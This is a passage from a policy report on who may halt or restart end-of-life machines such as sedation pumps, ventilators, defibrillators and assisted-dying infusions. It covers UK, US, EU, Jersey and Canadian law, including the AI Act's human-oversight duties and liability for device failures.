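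| Assisted-dying infusion | Stops further delivery but cannot remove what has already entered the body | The patient may survive in a confused or frightened state, or be unable to communicate | Follow a plan made with the patient beforehand, including whether to give emergency treatment | Possibly soon after the start, before anyone can see an effect |

The ventilator is the easiest of these to halt in the wrong way. During a withdrawal, "stop" could mean stop reducing support or stop the ventilator, which have opposite effects on the patient. Pausing halfway can also exhaust the patient, who may tolerate a level of support for two minutes but not for an hour. Staff should name the result they want, such as "hold support here" or "go back to full support". Manufacturers could label the controls in the same way. A sedation pump with separate buttons for "hold this rate" and "stop infusion"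 would be safer than one with a single button whose effect depends on the mode.

With both kinds of infusion, the drug already delivered keeps taking effect after the pump stops, as in the overshoot example. In palliative sedation, the patient usually just sleeps a little more deeply for a while. In assisted dying, a patient may still be awake and seem unaffected when stopping the pump can no longer save them. A stop button on such a device could give everyone in the room false confidence, especially if they have seen stop buttons work instantly on other machines.

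The point of no return also varies between patients, and the clinician cannot reliably tell when it is approaching. Staff should plan as if it comes when the infusion starts. If a patient asks to stop after that, staff should still halt the infusion at once, because the assumption may be wrong and the patient may survive. But someone who survives a partial infusion could be injured and unable to say what they want, so the clinician needs to explain this possibility beforehand and ask what treatment the patient would want.

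## Who may halt a procedure and who may restart it

Most bedside machines have a stop control that anyone in the room can reach. A son who thinks a sedation pump is killing his mother can stop it as easily as her nurse can, though he has no authority to do so. If his mother also has an implanted defibrillator, she has the right to refuse its shocks but cannot switch it off herself.

### Four separate powers

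Halting and restarting a machine involves four powers, often held by different people. The patient, or someone the law allows to decide for them, has the right to refuse treatment. A person with authority to order a halt can require staff to stop the machine. To carry out the halt, someone must be present with the right equipment and skill. Authority to restart the machine may belong to someone other than the person who halted it.

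The table describes the usual position in the UK and the US. Guidance seldom mentions restarting, so the last column is partly inferred from who may start the treatment.

| Person | Right to refuse treatment | Authority to order a halt | Ability to halt | Authority to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes, with capacity | Yes, by refusing | Often none, if sedated, paralysed or fitted with an implant | Can consent to a restart but cannot usually insist on one |
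| Attending physician | No | Yes | Good at the bedside, none from home | Yes, with consent or in the patient's interests |
| Bedside nurse | No | In an emergency or under an existing order | Usually the best of anyone | Only under an existing order |
| Legal surrogate | Yes, if the patient lacks capacity | Yes, by refusing for the patient | Can reach the controls but may not understand them | Can consent for the patient |
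| Relatives | No, unless one is also the surrogate | No, but they can ask for an urgent review | Same as the surrogate | No |
| Device technician | No | For a technical fault | Sometimes the only person with the equipment | Only on a clinician's instruction |
| Remote operator | No | Only if the hospital has granted it | Depends on the connection | Only with a clinician at the bedside |

Whether a relative can act as a patient's surrogate depends on local law. In England and Wales, next of kin can refuse life-sustaining treatment for an adult only if the patient has formally given them that power. Many US states have a ranked list of relatives who may decide if the patient has appointed nobody. A nurse on duty at night needs to know which relative, if any, has this power, so the name should be kept with the orders for the machine. Surrogates must follow the patient's known wishes, and they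 cannot request assisted dying on the patient's behalf in any of the jurisdictions compared below.

Technicians need the authority to stop a procedure, but only for equipment faults. An engineer who notices that an eye tracker has lost its calibration should be able to prevent an infusion from starting without first persuading a doctor. A remote operator might reasonably halt a pump that is delivering ten times the set rate, since the fault is clear from the data. The same operator should not halt sedation over a brain-wave reading that looks low, because only someone in the room can see how the patient is.

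### Implanted defibrillators

Defibrillators are the best-documented example, because in 2010 the European Heart Rhythm Association and the US-based Heart Rhythm Society each published a consensus statement on switching them off. The cardiologist Rachel Lampert led the American statement, which held that a patient with capacity may have any implanted heart device deactivated, even if death follows, and that a surrogate may decide for a patient without capacity. The responsible doctor orders the deactivation, and someone trained to programme the device carries it out. Manufacturers' representatives often have the equipment and the skill, but under the statement they should act only when supervised by medical staff.

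A later international statement, *Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades*, recommends discussing deactivation as part of advance care planning, involving carers, the family doctor and palliative care staff. It suggests raising the subject as early as the first implant, by explaining that the patient need not have the generator replaced later. It also warns that patients may wonder "are you giving up on me?" or believe that they will die as soon as the device is switched off. Turning off the shocks does not stop the heart. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* sees no need to turn off pacing as well for a patient who wants only comfort care, because patients can rarely feel pacing.

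In the UK, the main national guidance is Resuscitation Council UK's *Cardiovascular implanted electronic devices in people towards the end of life* (2020), which dates back to 2015. West Midlands Palliative Care's *ICD deactivation guidance* adapts the Council's advice for hospitals, hospices and home care, and says that deactivation must be a shared decision. Sharing the decision is good practice, but it cannot give the doctor a veto, because the decision is already made once a patient with capacity refuses further shocks.

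Practice falls well short of the guidance. Al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, reviewed the records of 1,606 defibrillator patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. Staff had turned off the shock function before death in 42% of cases. The share rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but nearly all of the increase came before 2015. Excluding sudden deaths, which leave no time to act, raises the overall figure only to 45%.

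A third of the deactivations took place on the last day of life. Staff had deactivated the device in 59% of patients who died of cancer but only 45% of those who died of heart failure. Al Jaff and colleagues point out that heart failure is harder to predict, because patients repeatedly get worse and then recover. Even so, hospitals missed some obvious opportunities to ask patients whether they still wanted the shocks. In the last year of their lives, 173 patients had an operation to replace the device.

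Estimates of how many patients receive shocks just before death vary widely. *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure* cites an American analysis in which 12% of 83 patients with active devices had a shock in their last 24 hours, and a Swedish study that put the probability at 24% (margin of error 11% to 37%). *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator deactivation and advance care planning* gives a figure of up to 33% for patients with an active device whose death is not sudden. The patients differed between studies. For example, most patients in a Swedish study that examined devices after death had already survived a dangerous heart rhythm, which makes further shocks more likely.

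In the Dutch hospital, 41% of the defibrillator patients who died in 2022 still had active devices. If between 12% and 33% of those patients received a shock on their last day, that would be between one in 20 and one in seven of all defibrillator patients who died. This estimate is rough because it combines different groups of patients, but it means many people may receive painful shocks on their last day from a device that someone could have switched off in minutes.

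### Magnets and conscientious objection

At night, programming equipment and staff trained to use it may be unavailable. Many patients have a home monitor that sends data to the clinic, but these monitors generally cannot change the device's settings, so a remote cardiologist may see that a patient is being shocked but be unable to stop it.

MedIndex's *ICD deactivation towards the end of life* advises taping a ring-shaped magnet over the device to stop repeated painful shocks. A cardiac physiologist, the specialist who programmes heart devices, still has to deactivate it formally. A nurse needs very little training to apply the magnet, but must have one nearby. Donaldson's *ICD deactivation*, a guideline for the Scottish Borders last reviewed in February 2026, lists five magnets in the cardiology department, two on one ward and one in the emergency department, with more to follow in other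 clinical areas if needed. A hospice with no magnet of its own would have to send for one while the shocks continued.

The Heart Rhythm Society's 2010 statement allows clinicians to refuse to deactivate a device on grounds of conscience, but they must not abandon the patient, so they have to involve a colleague who will do it. Clinicians object more often to deactivating pacemakers than defibrillators, because some patients depend on pacing to stay alive. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*, a survey in Germany, found that cardiologists were more willing to deactivate pacemakers in principle than in the cases it described. In three such cases, one, four and eight respondents said they would refuse because they had seen patients suffer after a similar deactivation.

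Fear that the patient will become breathless is a clinical concern more than a matter of conscience, and the doctor can arrange treatment for breathlessness beforehand. If the doctor believes that the act itself is wrong, a colleague needs to take over, and a small hospital should find out before the night shift whether one is available.

### Assisted dying: who has to be present

Clinicians have less freedom to leave during an assisted death than to leave a sedated patient, although the rules vary. Canada is a useful comparison because its criminal code explicitly addresses failed attempts.

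| | Netherlands | Jersey | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2002 | Ratified in 2026, but the procedure is not yet in force | In force since 2016 |
| Clinician presence when patients take the substance themselves | The doctor stays with the patient or close by until death, under the review committees' guidance | The practitioner watches the patient take it, then stays with or near them until death | Federal law requires it if the patient has arranged for the clinician to finish a failed attempt |
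| Patient withdrawal | At any time | At any time before the drugs are administered | At any time |
| If the patient's own attempt fails | The doctor may complete it | The practitioner may complete it with advance or current consent, or under a waiver | The clinician may complete it under a prior written arrangement, if the patient has lost capacity |

The Privy Council's *Assisted Dying (Jersey) Law 2026* (2026), the full ratified text, requires a second professional, who must be a doctor, a nurse or another registered practitioner, to watch the preparation and administration of the drugs. The practitioner must delay if there is a practical reason not to proceed, such as vomiting or a request from the patient to wait. They then set a new time, consulting the patient as far as practicable, and record it in the care plan. Jersey Law's official consolidated version, *Assisted Dying (Jersey)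 Law 2026* (2026), marks the whole part describing the procedure as not in force. Government of Jersey's *Jersey's assisted dying law granted Royal Assent* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected start of the service.

The Isle of Man's law is not in force either. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Assisted dying* reports that the UK Ministry of Justice questioned the Bill's compatibility with human rights. *Isle of Man Assisted Dying Bill sent for Royal Assent* (2026), by Humanists UK, which campaigns for assisted dying, reports that the island's parliament approved amendments in June 2026 by 16 votes to 6 in one chamber and 5 to 1 in the other. The amendments include an explicit right to withdraw at any time, according to Isle of Man Today's *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*, and in July the Bill was still waiting for Royal Assent. *Jersey passes assisted dying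 law*, a news article, says that the Manx Bill requires patients to take the substance themselves, whereas Jersey lets them choose to have a doctor administer it.

Oregon, where assisted dying has been legal since 1997, does not require a clinician to be present. Only the patient may administer the substance, so nobody else may lawfully complete a failed attempt. The state's annual reports record a small number of patients who regained consciousness after taking the substance.

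### When an assisted death goes wrong

The best evidence on what doctors do when an attempt fails is old and comes from the Netherlands. *Clinical Problems with the Performance of Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (Groenewoud, van der Heide and colleagues, 2000) combined interviews with Dutch doctors about 649 deaths. The doctor had intended to let the patient take the substance in 114 cases and to perform euthanasia in the other 535.

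| Problem | Assisted suicide intended | Euthanasia intended |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as difficulty finding a vein | 10% | 5% |
| Complication, such as vomiting | 7% | 3% |
| Completion, such as a slow death or waking from coma | 15% | 5% |

In 21 of the 114 intended assisted suicides, the doctor administered a lethal drug. In 12 cases the reason was a problem with completion, including two in which the patient had woken from a coma. In another five, the patient could not take all of the drug. One of these patients vomited, for example, and another fell asleep too soon. The doctors gave no specific reason in the other four cases. Doctors were continuously present in only 52% of the assisted suicides, and in 18% they came only after someone called them.

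These figures probably do not describe current practice. The cases date from the mid-1990s or earlier, and the doctors reported on their own work, so they may have played down problems. Later Dutch data are less detailed. The national review committees have recently recorded around 200 cases a year in which patients took the substance themselves, compared with more than 8,000 in which a doctor administered it. A doctor completed what the patient had begun in a few dozen cases a year at most. Some patients still need a doctor to finish the procedure, but these counts do not show how often other complications occur.

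The Dutch results apply only partly to an infusion device such as Italy's AICO. Problems with completion occurred in 13% of cases in which the first drug was given by mouth or rectally, but in 3% of those in which it was injected or infused. A patient who starts an infusion with their eyes should therefore face a lower risk than someone who has to swallow. But some risk remains, and an Italian doctor cannot lawfully do what the Dutch doctors did. If the line came out partway through the infusion and the patient lost consciousness, the patient could not restart the pump and nobody else would be allowed to. The only lawful options would be to care for the patient while they died or to try to save them, depending on what the patient had chosen beforehand.

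### Stopping without capacity

Patients need capacity to consent to an assisted death, but there is a strong argument that they should not need it to stop one. A confused patient who pushes the clinician's hand away may no longer understand the earlier decision, but ignoring the gesture could mean killing someone who does not want to die.

Jersey follows this reasoning in one situation, where a patient made a final request during care planning, waived the need to have capacity on the day, and later lost capacity. The Privy Council text then allows the practitioner to start only if the patient shows no refusal or resistance. Canada has a similar rule for patients who waive final consent, but does not count involuntary words, sounds or gestures made in response to contact, such as flinching from a needle, as refusal or resistance. Dutch doctors have more room to interpret a patient's reactions.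 In 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let stand the acquittal of a doctor who had ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia on the basis of her earlier written directive. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held the woman when she moved during the procedure.

The Canadian rule is more workable than a strict ban on proceeding after any movement, because a reflex does not express a wish. But it leaves the clinician to decide which movements are reflexes when they are already committed to going ahead. It could help to let the witness in Jersey's procedure stop it whenever they see possible resistance, without having to convince the practitioner.

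Jersey's rules are less clear once a procedure has begun. A patient can withdraw at any time before the drugs "are administered", but the wording does not settle whether that right ends when an infusion starts or when it finishes. Patients can also consent in advance to having a failed attempt completed. The article on failed attempts allows the practitioner to rely on that consent, but does not cover a patient who wakes up and refuses. The practitioner should clearly stop in that case, since the article permits completion but does not require it. The law requires detailed protocols for medical complications, and these would be a good place to state that the practitioner should stop.

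Some politicians objected to the waiver. Channel 103's *Assistant Health Minister seeks change to assisted dying law* reports that Deputy Ward thought it could be open to manipulation and coercion, and wanted to remove it. An opponent quoted in Bailiwick Express' *Health staff shortages fuel fears over assisted dying capacity checks* argued that once a patient is unconscious and cannot say yes or no, nobody should intervene and staff should keep the patient comfortable instead. This would prevent staff from completing a procedure the patient did not want, but it would leave a patient who had feared a long or failed death without the help they had asked for. The ratified law keeps the waiver and lets patients decide whether to use it.

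A practitioner who objects to taking part can further complicate a procedure. The right to refuse is already in force under Jersey law. It covers preparing the equipment and being present while someone else prepares it, which should protect most technicians who are asked to set up a pump. Clinicians who have registered for a role in assisted dying generally lose this right. But the practitioner in charge may still decline to administer the drugs personally, and the right to refuse overrides other duties under the law. A patient could therefore choose to take the drugs themselves, consent to the practitioner completing the procedure if that fails, and then find that the practitioner will not do it. The care plan should record who would complete the procedure in that case.

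### Who may restart

An attractive rule for machines used on dying patients is that anyone may halt a procedure but only the responsible clinician may restart it, because this is easy to remember and lets the person who first notices a mistake act on it. The usual model is Toyota's assembly line, where any worker can pull a cord when something is wrong. The cord first calls a team leader, however, and the line stops only if the leader has not solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work station.

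Whether to allow anyone to halt depends on what an unnecessary halt would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the procedure really should stop, $H$ the harm of continuing if it should stop, and $h$ the harm of stopping if it should continue. Halting is better on average when

$$p > \frac{h}{H+h}$$

Before an assisted-dying infusion starts, a needless halt usually causes the patient some distress and a delay, whereas failing to halt when necessary could cause an unwanted death. If that death is 1,000 times worse, a chance of about one in 1,000 that it will happen is enough to justify halting. In palliative sedation, a needless halt can be the more harmful error. If waking in severe distress is three times as bad as a short period of unnecessary sedation, someone should halt only if they are more than 75% sure that something is wrong. These weights are invented, and an obvious overdose would call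 for different ones, but a frightened relative will rarely have good reason to be that sure.

The rule also depends on what is being halted. Stopping a defibrillator removes protection from a fatal heart rhythm, so a visitor should not be allowed to place a magnet over the device of a patient who still wants shocks. During a ventilator withdrawal, anyone on the staff should be able to pause a reduction in support, but restoring full support could impose a treatment that the patient has refused. The first half of the rule would be better if it let anyone pause a step that cannot be undone, but let only clinicians interrupt treatment that is relieving suffering.

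The hardest cases involve relatives. Before an assisted death, a daughter may say that her father has changed his mind. Staff should pause and ask him alone, because she may be right and a short delay does little harm. If he wants to continue, her objection should not delay the procedure further. Once the infusion has started, staff should treat a report that he has asked to stop as urgent, but her own opposition is not enough to halt it. Halting on her word alone could leave him alive but injured, against his wishes.

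Jersey gives some relatives a legal way to stop the process. Under the Privy Council text, if someone who "purports to have a special interest" appeals to the court, the practitioner cannot proceed until the appeal ends. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Plans to remove legal clause that could allow relatives to block assisted* (2026), the panel reviewing the draft considered this provision out of step with other countries and warned of delay and conflict. An appeal could expose coercion that doctors had missed, but it could also use up the time of a patient expected to die within days, so the court would have to hear such appeals very quickly.

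The rule on who may restart a procedure also needs changing. In assisted dying, if the patient has halted the procedure, restarting it requires a new request from the patient as well as the clinician's authority. Jersey, Canada and the Netherlands allow a clinician to complete a death after the patient has lost consciousness, but this is acceptable only because the patient agreed to it in advance and has not since objected. In palliative sedation, waiting for the responsible clinician can cause suffering, particularly at night.

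### One nurse and a doctor on the telephone

Suppose a woman in a hospice is under palliative sedation for agitation. One nurse is on duty, and the doctor is at home. At three in the morning the woman's son notices long pauses in her breathing, decides the drug is killing her, and stops the pump.

As in the earlier example, distress returns about 22 minutes after the infusion stops, and a restarted infusion takes five minutes to work. The nurse is with another patient and takes ten minutes to arrive. She examines the woman for two minutes and finds no sign of an overdose; pauses in breathing are common near death. She then rings the doctor, who calls back 15 minutes later.

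| | Only the doctor may restart | The nurse may restart under a written order |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse arrives | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| She examines the patient | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Doctor calls back | 15 minutes | Not needed first |
| Sedative takes effect | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 32 minutes | 17 minutes |

If only the doctor may restart the pump, the patient is in distress for about ten minutes. With a written order, the nurse can restart it five minutes before the distress would begin. The order could let her return the pump to its previous rate, but no higher, after examining the patient. If she found signs of an overdose, she would leave the pump off and ask the doctor for help. Otherwise, she would still call the doctor, but could restart the pump first.

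The son had no authority to stop the pump, although he was right to worry about a change that nobody had explained to him. Staff could have warned him about the pauses and shown him the call bell. A keypad lock would also have prevented him from stopping the infusion, while letting the nurse stop it with a code. With a lock, someone has to answer the bell promptly, because the family can no longer stop the pump if it really is giving too much.

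Later that night the woman becomes restless, and the doctor, still on the telephone, tells the nurse to increase the sedative. The nurse suspects that a full bladder is the cause. The doctor has authority to prescribe the increase, but only the nurse can examine the woman, so the nurse should be free to decline until she has done that. Both would then have to agree before deepening sedation, but either could insist on a pause. If they still disagreed after the examination, a second doctor would have to decide, and the hospice should have arranged in advance which doctor to call.

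Suppose a woman has told her doctor that she wants no more shocks from her defibrillator, but it shocks her again before the physiologist is due to visit on Monday. The nurse can tape a magnet over the device immediately, because she is carrying out a refusal the patient has already made. She should then ring the doctor, check the tape whenever she turns the woman, and make sure the physiologist still visits.

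The decision would be harder if nobody had asked the woman about shocks. She cannot answer now, and suspending them could allow a fatal heart rhythm to continue. But the device is hurting her when she is already dying, and the nurse can remove the magnet if the doctor disagrees. The nurse would be justified in applying it while calling the doctor, and a written order could make this clear before the night begins.

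### Protecting staff who override a machine

A nurse who stops a pump, refuses a telephone order or ignores a computer's recommendation may have to justify the decision to a manager. If she expects punishment, she is more likely to let the machine continue. The California legislator Liz Ortega told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, that health workers face a "double bind" in which they are blamed if they follow a system that turns out to be wrong and risk retaliation if they override it.

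Her bill, AB 2575, would have banned employers from retaliating against workers over a professional decision to rely on a clinical AI system or not. Workers could have complained to the state's labor commissioner. The California Hospital Association and its allies objected that the bill gave any health worker "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review or supervision, which could harm patients. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he thought the bill's test for proving retaliation was impractical and the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical decisions.

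A nurse working alone at night cannot wait for a review before stopping an overdose. The hospitals are reasonably concerned that a worker may override a machine that is right, but they can review the decision afterwards. Reviewers should ask whether it was reasonable given what the nurse could see at the time, not whether it turned out to be correct. The governor's second objection is about who would judge these disputes. A panel that includes clinicians could address it.

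On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that health facilities will have to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed staff's ability to use independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The law puts a duty on the employer but does not give a punished worker the route to complain that AB 2575 offered. A federal proposal would require health care settings to let people override AI systems that recommend clinical decisions, according to *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), from the senator's office.

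These measures mainly cover software that gives advice, so they fit a closed-loop sedation pump poorly. AB 1979 does forbid facilities from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that require a licence, but whether an automatic dose change counts as one might depend on how much of the decision a clinician had already made by setting the target and limits.

Jersey law forbids employers to dismiss employees or treat them less favourably because they refused to take part in assisted dying. This protects a nurse who declines at the outset, but is less certain to cover one who takes part willingly and then stops a procedure because the patient seems to hesitate. Without waiting for legislation, hospitals could promise in writing not to punish a halt made in good faith. They could also review cases in which staff let a machine continue despite signs of trouble, because if managers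 examine only the halts, staff will learn that it is safer for them not to intervene.

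## Legal duties and responsibility for harm

A hospital's promise not to punish staff who halt a machine in good faith does not bind regulators or courts. Regulators set the duties of manufacturers and hospitals in advance, and courts decide who is responsible for harm after it occurs. The EU has gone further than the US or the UK in making human oversight of AI a legal duty, but that duty does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

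### Article 14 and Article 26 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body (an independent organisation that checks products before sale) must assess. Infusion pumps and ventilators need this assessment.

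For the Act to apply, the software also has to count as AI. The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act would therefore probably not cover a sedation pump that runs the PID formula with gains chosen by engineers, but it would cover a pump that had learned its dosing from patient data, even if both gave the same doses.

Article 14 covers design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The manufacturer can build them into the machine or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

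- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state

Article 14 leaves designers to define a safe state, and for a sedated patient, stopping the drug may be the wrong one. It requires awareness of automation bias, but in the research described earlier, people trained about the bias missed as many events as those who weren't. It requires two competent people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and no equivalent rule covers irreversible medical actions.

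The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately. To stop using an automated sedation pump, a hospital would need ordinary pumps ready and staff who could still set the rate by hand.

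"Support" is arguably the most important word in Article 26 for a nurse working at night. A nurse who has training and authority but too many patients plainly lacks support in the ordinary sense, although courts have not yet decided how much the law requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, the events that should trigger intervention and a route for escalating problems.

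### How the Omnibus affects medical devices

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 with a law that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

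The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices after the Omnibus, which moved machinery into a group of products for which sector laws will set the AI requirements. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry's trade body, objected that manufacturers should have had to comply only through medical device law. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from an association of notified bodies, replied in effect that this would have made little difference to developers, because the same requirements would have moved into the device rules.

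The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software used only for convenience or automation no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health. A program that controls a sedative dose should still qualify under that exception.

Manufacturers may nevertheless have fewer duties under the AI Act. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Device law could then replace Article 14 as the source of the manufacturer's design duties, but the hospital's duties would remain because Article 26 is outside those ranges.

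Older designs can also be exempt from the new rules. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. If a public hospital counts as a public authority, a private hospice could therefore keep buying an old design after the hospital had to replace or upgrade the same machine.

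These duties could change again before they begin. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same group as machinery, which *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes as central to its reforms. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026, by 28 to 3 with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that duplicate device law. The committee still wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote later that month, followed by negotiations with national governments. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new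 risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the reform does leave manufacturers' obligations in 2028 uncertain.

### US and UK requirements

Neither the US nor the UK has a general law equivalent to Article 14. Both regulate AI in medical devices mainly through their ordinary device rules.

| | EU | US | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight in the design | AI Act, from August 2028 for medical devices | FDA review of the particular device, with non-binding guidance on closed-loop control | General safety requirements for devices |
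| Hospital's duties | Article 26, from August 2028, plus national law | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device within 10 working days | In England, provide safe care and tell patients or families about serious safety incidents |
| Manufacturer's deadline for reporting harm | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death | Usually 30 days, or five working days in urgent cases | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death |

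The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, so a doctor may lawfully use a device for a purpose that the agency has not reviewed. A US hospice could connect a dying patient to a closed-loop pump cleared for surgery, even if the FDA had never considered whether the pump's safeguards suit such patients. In Britain, doctors also have some freedom to use devices outside the manufacturer's instructions, but they and their employer then take on more of the responsibility.

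The European Commission's proposed reform would extend the EU deadline for reporting some serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). For dying patients, though, the greater problem is probably that nobody recognises an incident. US hospitals must report a death if a device may have contributed to it, but staff who were expecting the patient to die have little reason to suspect a device such as a pump.

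### A machine that is not a medical device

Italy's Health Ministry decided that AICO was not a medical device because its purpose was not medical. Earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice support this reading, even though the definition of a medical device covers products that modify a physiological process, as a lethal infusion does. In *Brain Products* (2012), the court held that a system for recording brain activity was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose. In a 2014 case about synthetic cannabis, it held that substances that alter the body without benefiting health are not medicines. Neither case was about assisted dying, and no EU court appears to have ruled on a life-ending machine.

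If the Ministry is right, a life-ending machine also falls outside the AI Act's rules for high-risk medical devices, even if it uses advanced AI. The table lists other duties that might apply in the EU.

| Source of duty | Would it apply? | Settled or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | Not to the whole system, though a pump sold as a medical device had to comply | Follows from the Ministry's decision |
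| AI Act rules for medical devices | No | Settled if the machine is not a medical device |
| AI Act rules for listed uses | Perhaps, if AI helps a public authority decide who is eligible for a health service | Inferred |
| Machinery law | Probably, because a motorised pump has moving parts | Inferred |
| Consumer product safety law | Perhaps, if a patient who operates the machine counts as a consumer | Inferred |
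| Data protection law | Yes, if software alone decides whether someone has capacity | General rule settled, this use inferred |
| Negligence and criminal law | Yes | Settled, though details vary by country |

Data protection law is the most useful of these against a fully automated capacity test like the one planned for Sarco. It restricts decisions made only by software when they seriously affect someone. Where it allows such decisions with the person's explicit consent, that person can still ask for a human to intervene. But this right protects people the software wrongly rejects better than people it wrongly approves, because those approved are unlikely to ask for a review.

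Machinery law would normally require an emergency stop, but that requirement was written to prevent injuries to workers and bystanders. None of the duties in the table clearly requires an independent body to check that a life-ending machine starts only on the patient's command. Negligence and criminal law apply mainly after harm has occurred, when the patient, who would have the strongest complaint, may be dead.

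US law defines a medical device more broadly. A product can qualify without a medical purpose if its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body, which seems to include a life-ending infusion system. However, the US Justice Department concluded in 2019 that the FDA has no authority over products intended for lawful executions, reasoning in part that Congress could not have meant the agency to judge whether they were safe and effective. The opinion did not settle whether the FDA has authority over products used in assisted dying, but a manufacturer could make a similar argument. Britain's definition is close to the older EU one, so medical purpose would be at issue there too.

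Legislators could regulate devices used in assisted dying without calling it a treatment. EU device law already covers some products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers, because they carry the same risks as medical products. The assisted-dying bill that the UK House of Commons passed in June 2025 would require ministers to regulate devices used for self-administration. This more direct approach is better because a regulator could test for accidental starts and partial infusions without deciding whether death is a health benefit.

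### A failed pump and a late nurse

Suppose a software fault stops a closed-loop sedation pump at 02:00, and the alarm sounds immediately. The only nurse on duty is the supervising clinician for six patients and is helping one who has fallen. She reaches the pump at 02:25 and restarts the infusion by hand at 02:28. If distress returns 22 minutes after the infusion stops, as in the earlier example, the patient is in distress for 11 minutes, from 02:22 until the sedative takes effect at 02:33.

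Either a working pump or a nurse arriving within 14 minutes would have prevented the distress, so the fault and the delay were both necessary causes. To divide responsibility, a court would look at what each party should have done, because asking which cause was the "real" one does not help.

| Party | Possible failure | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Selling a defective pump, or assuming in its instructions that someone would always respond within minutes | The hospital had ignored an update that fixed the fault |
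| Software supplier | Supplying faulty code, or hiding a known weakness | The manufacturer altered the code or used it in a way the supplier had ruled out |
| Hospital | Having too few staff to answer alarms, or no backup | Two emergencies at once had defeated a reasonable staffing plan |
| Supervising clinician | Ignoring the alarm, or not calling available help | She was giving another patient urgent care |

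The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, weakens the manufacturer's position. It treats software as a product. The patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that a nurse was late, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital in a separate dispute.

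The software supplier can also be liable if its component was defective. Under the Omnibus, the maker of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. The agreement should make the fault easier to trace, although a patient still needs a court or regulator to obtain the documents.

In the US, a patient's chances of winning a claim over a pump depend partly on how the FDA reviewed it. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, as SEDASYS did. Most infusion pumps go through a less demanding review, which usually leaves patients free to sue.

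In the English case *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1989), a woman giving birth to twins waited more than an hour for a suitable doctor, partly because the hospital was split between two sites, and the second twin suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the health authority liable. A hospital that knows one nurse cannot attend to six pumps is in a similar position, because the delay results from how it arranged its staff.

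The nurse in this case has a good defence, because courts generally ask what a reasonable nurse would have done in her position, and a reasonable nurse would not have abandoned a patient on the floor. Her defence would be weaker if she had silenced the alarm from a central screen and then forgotten it.

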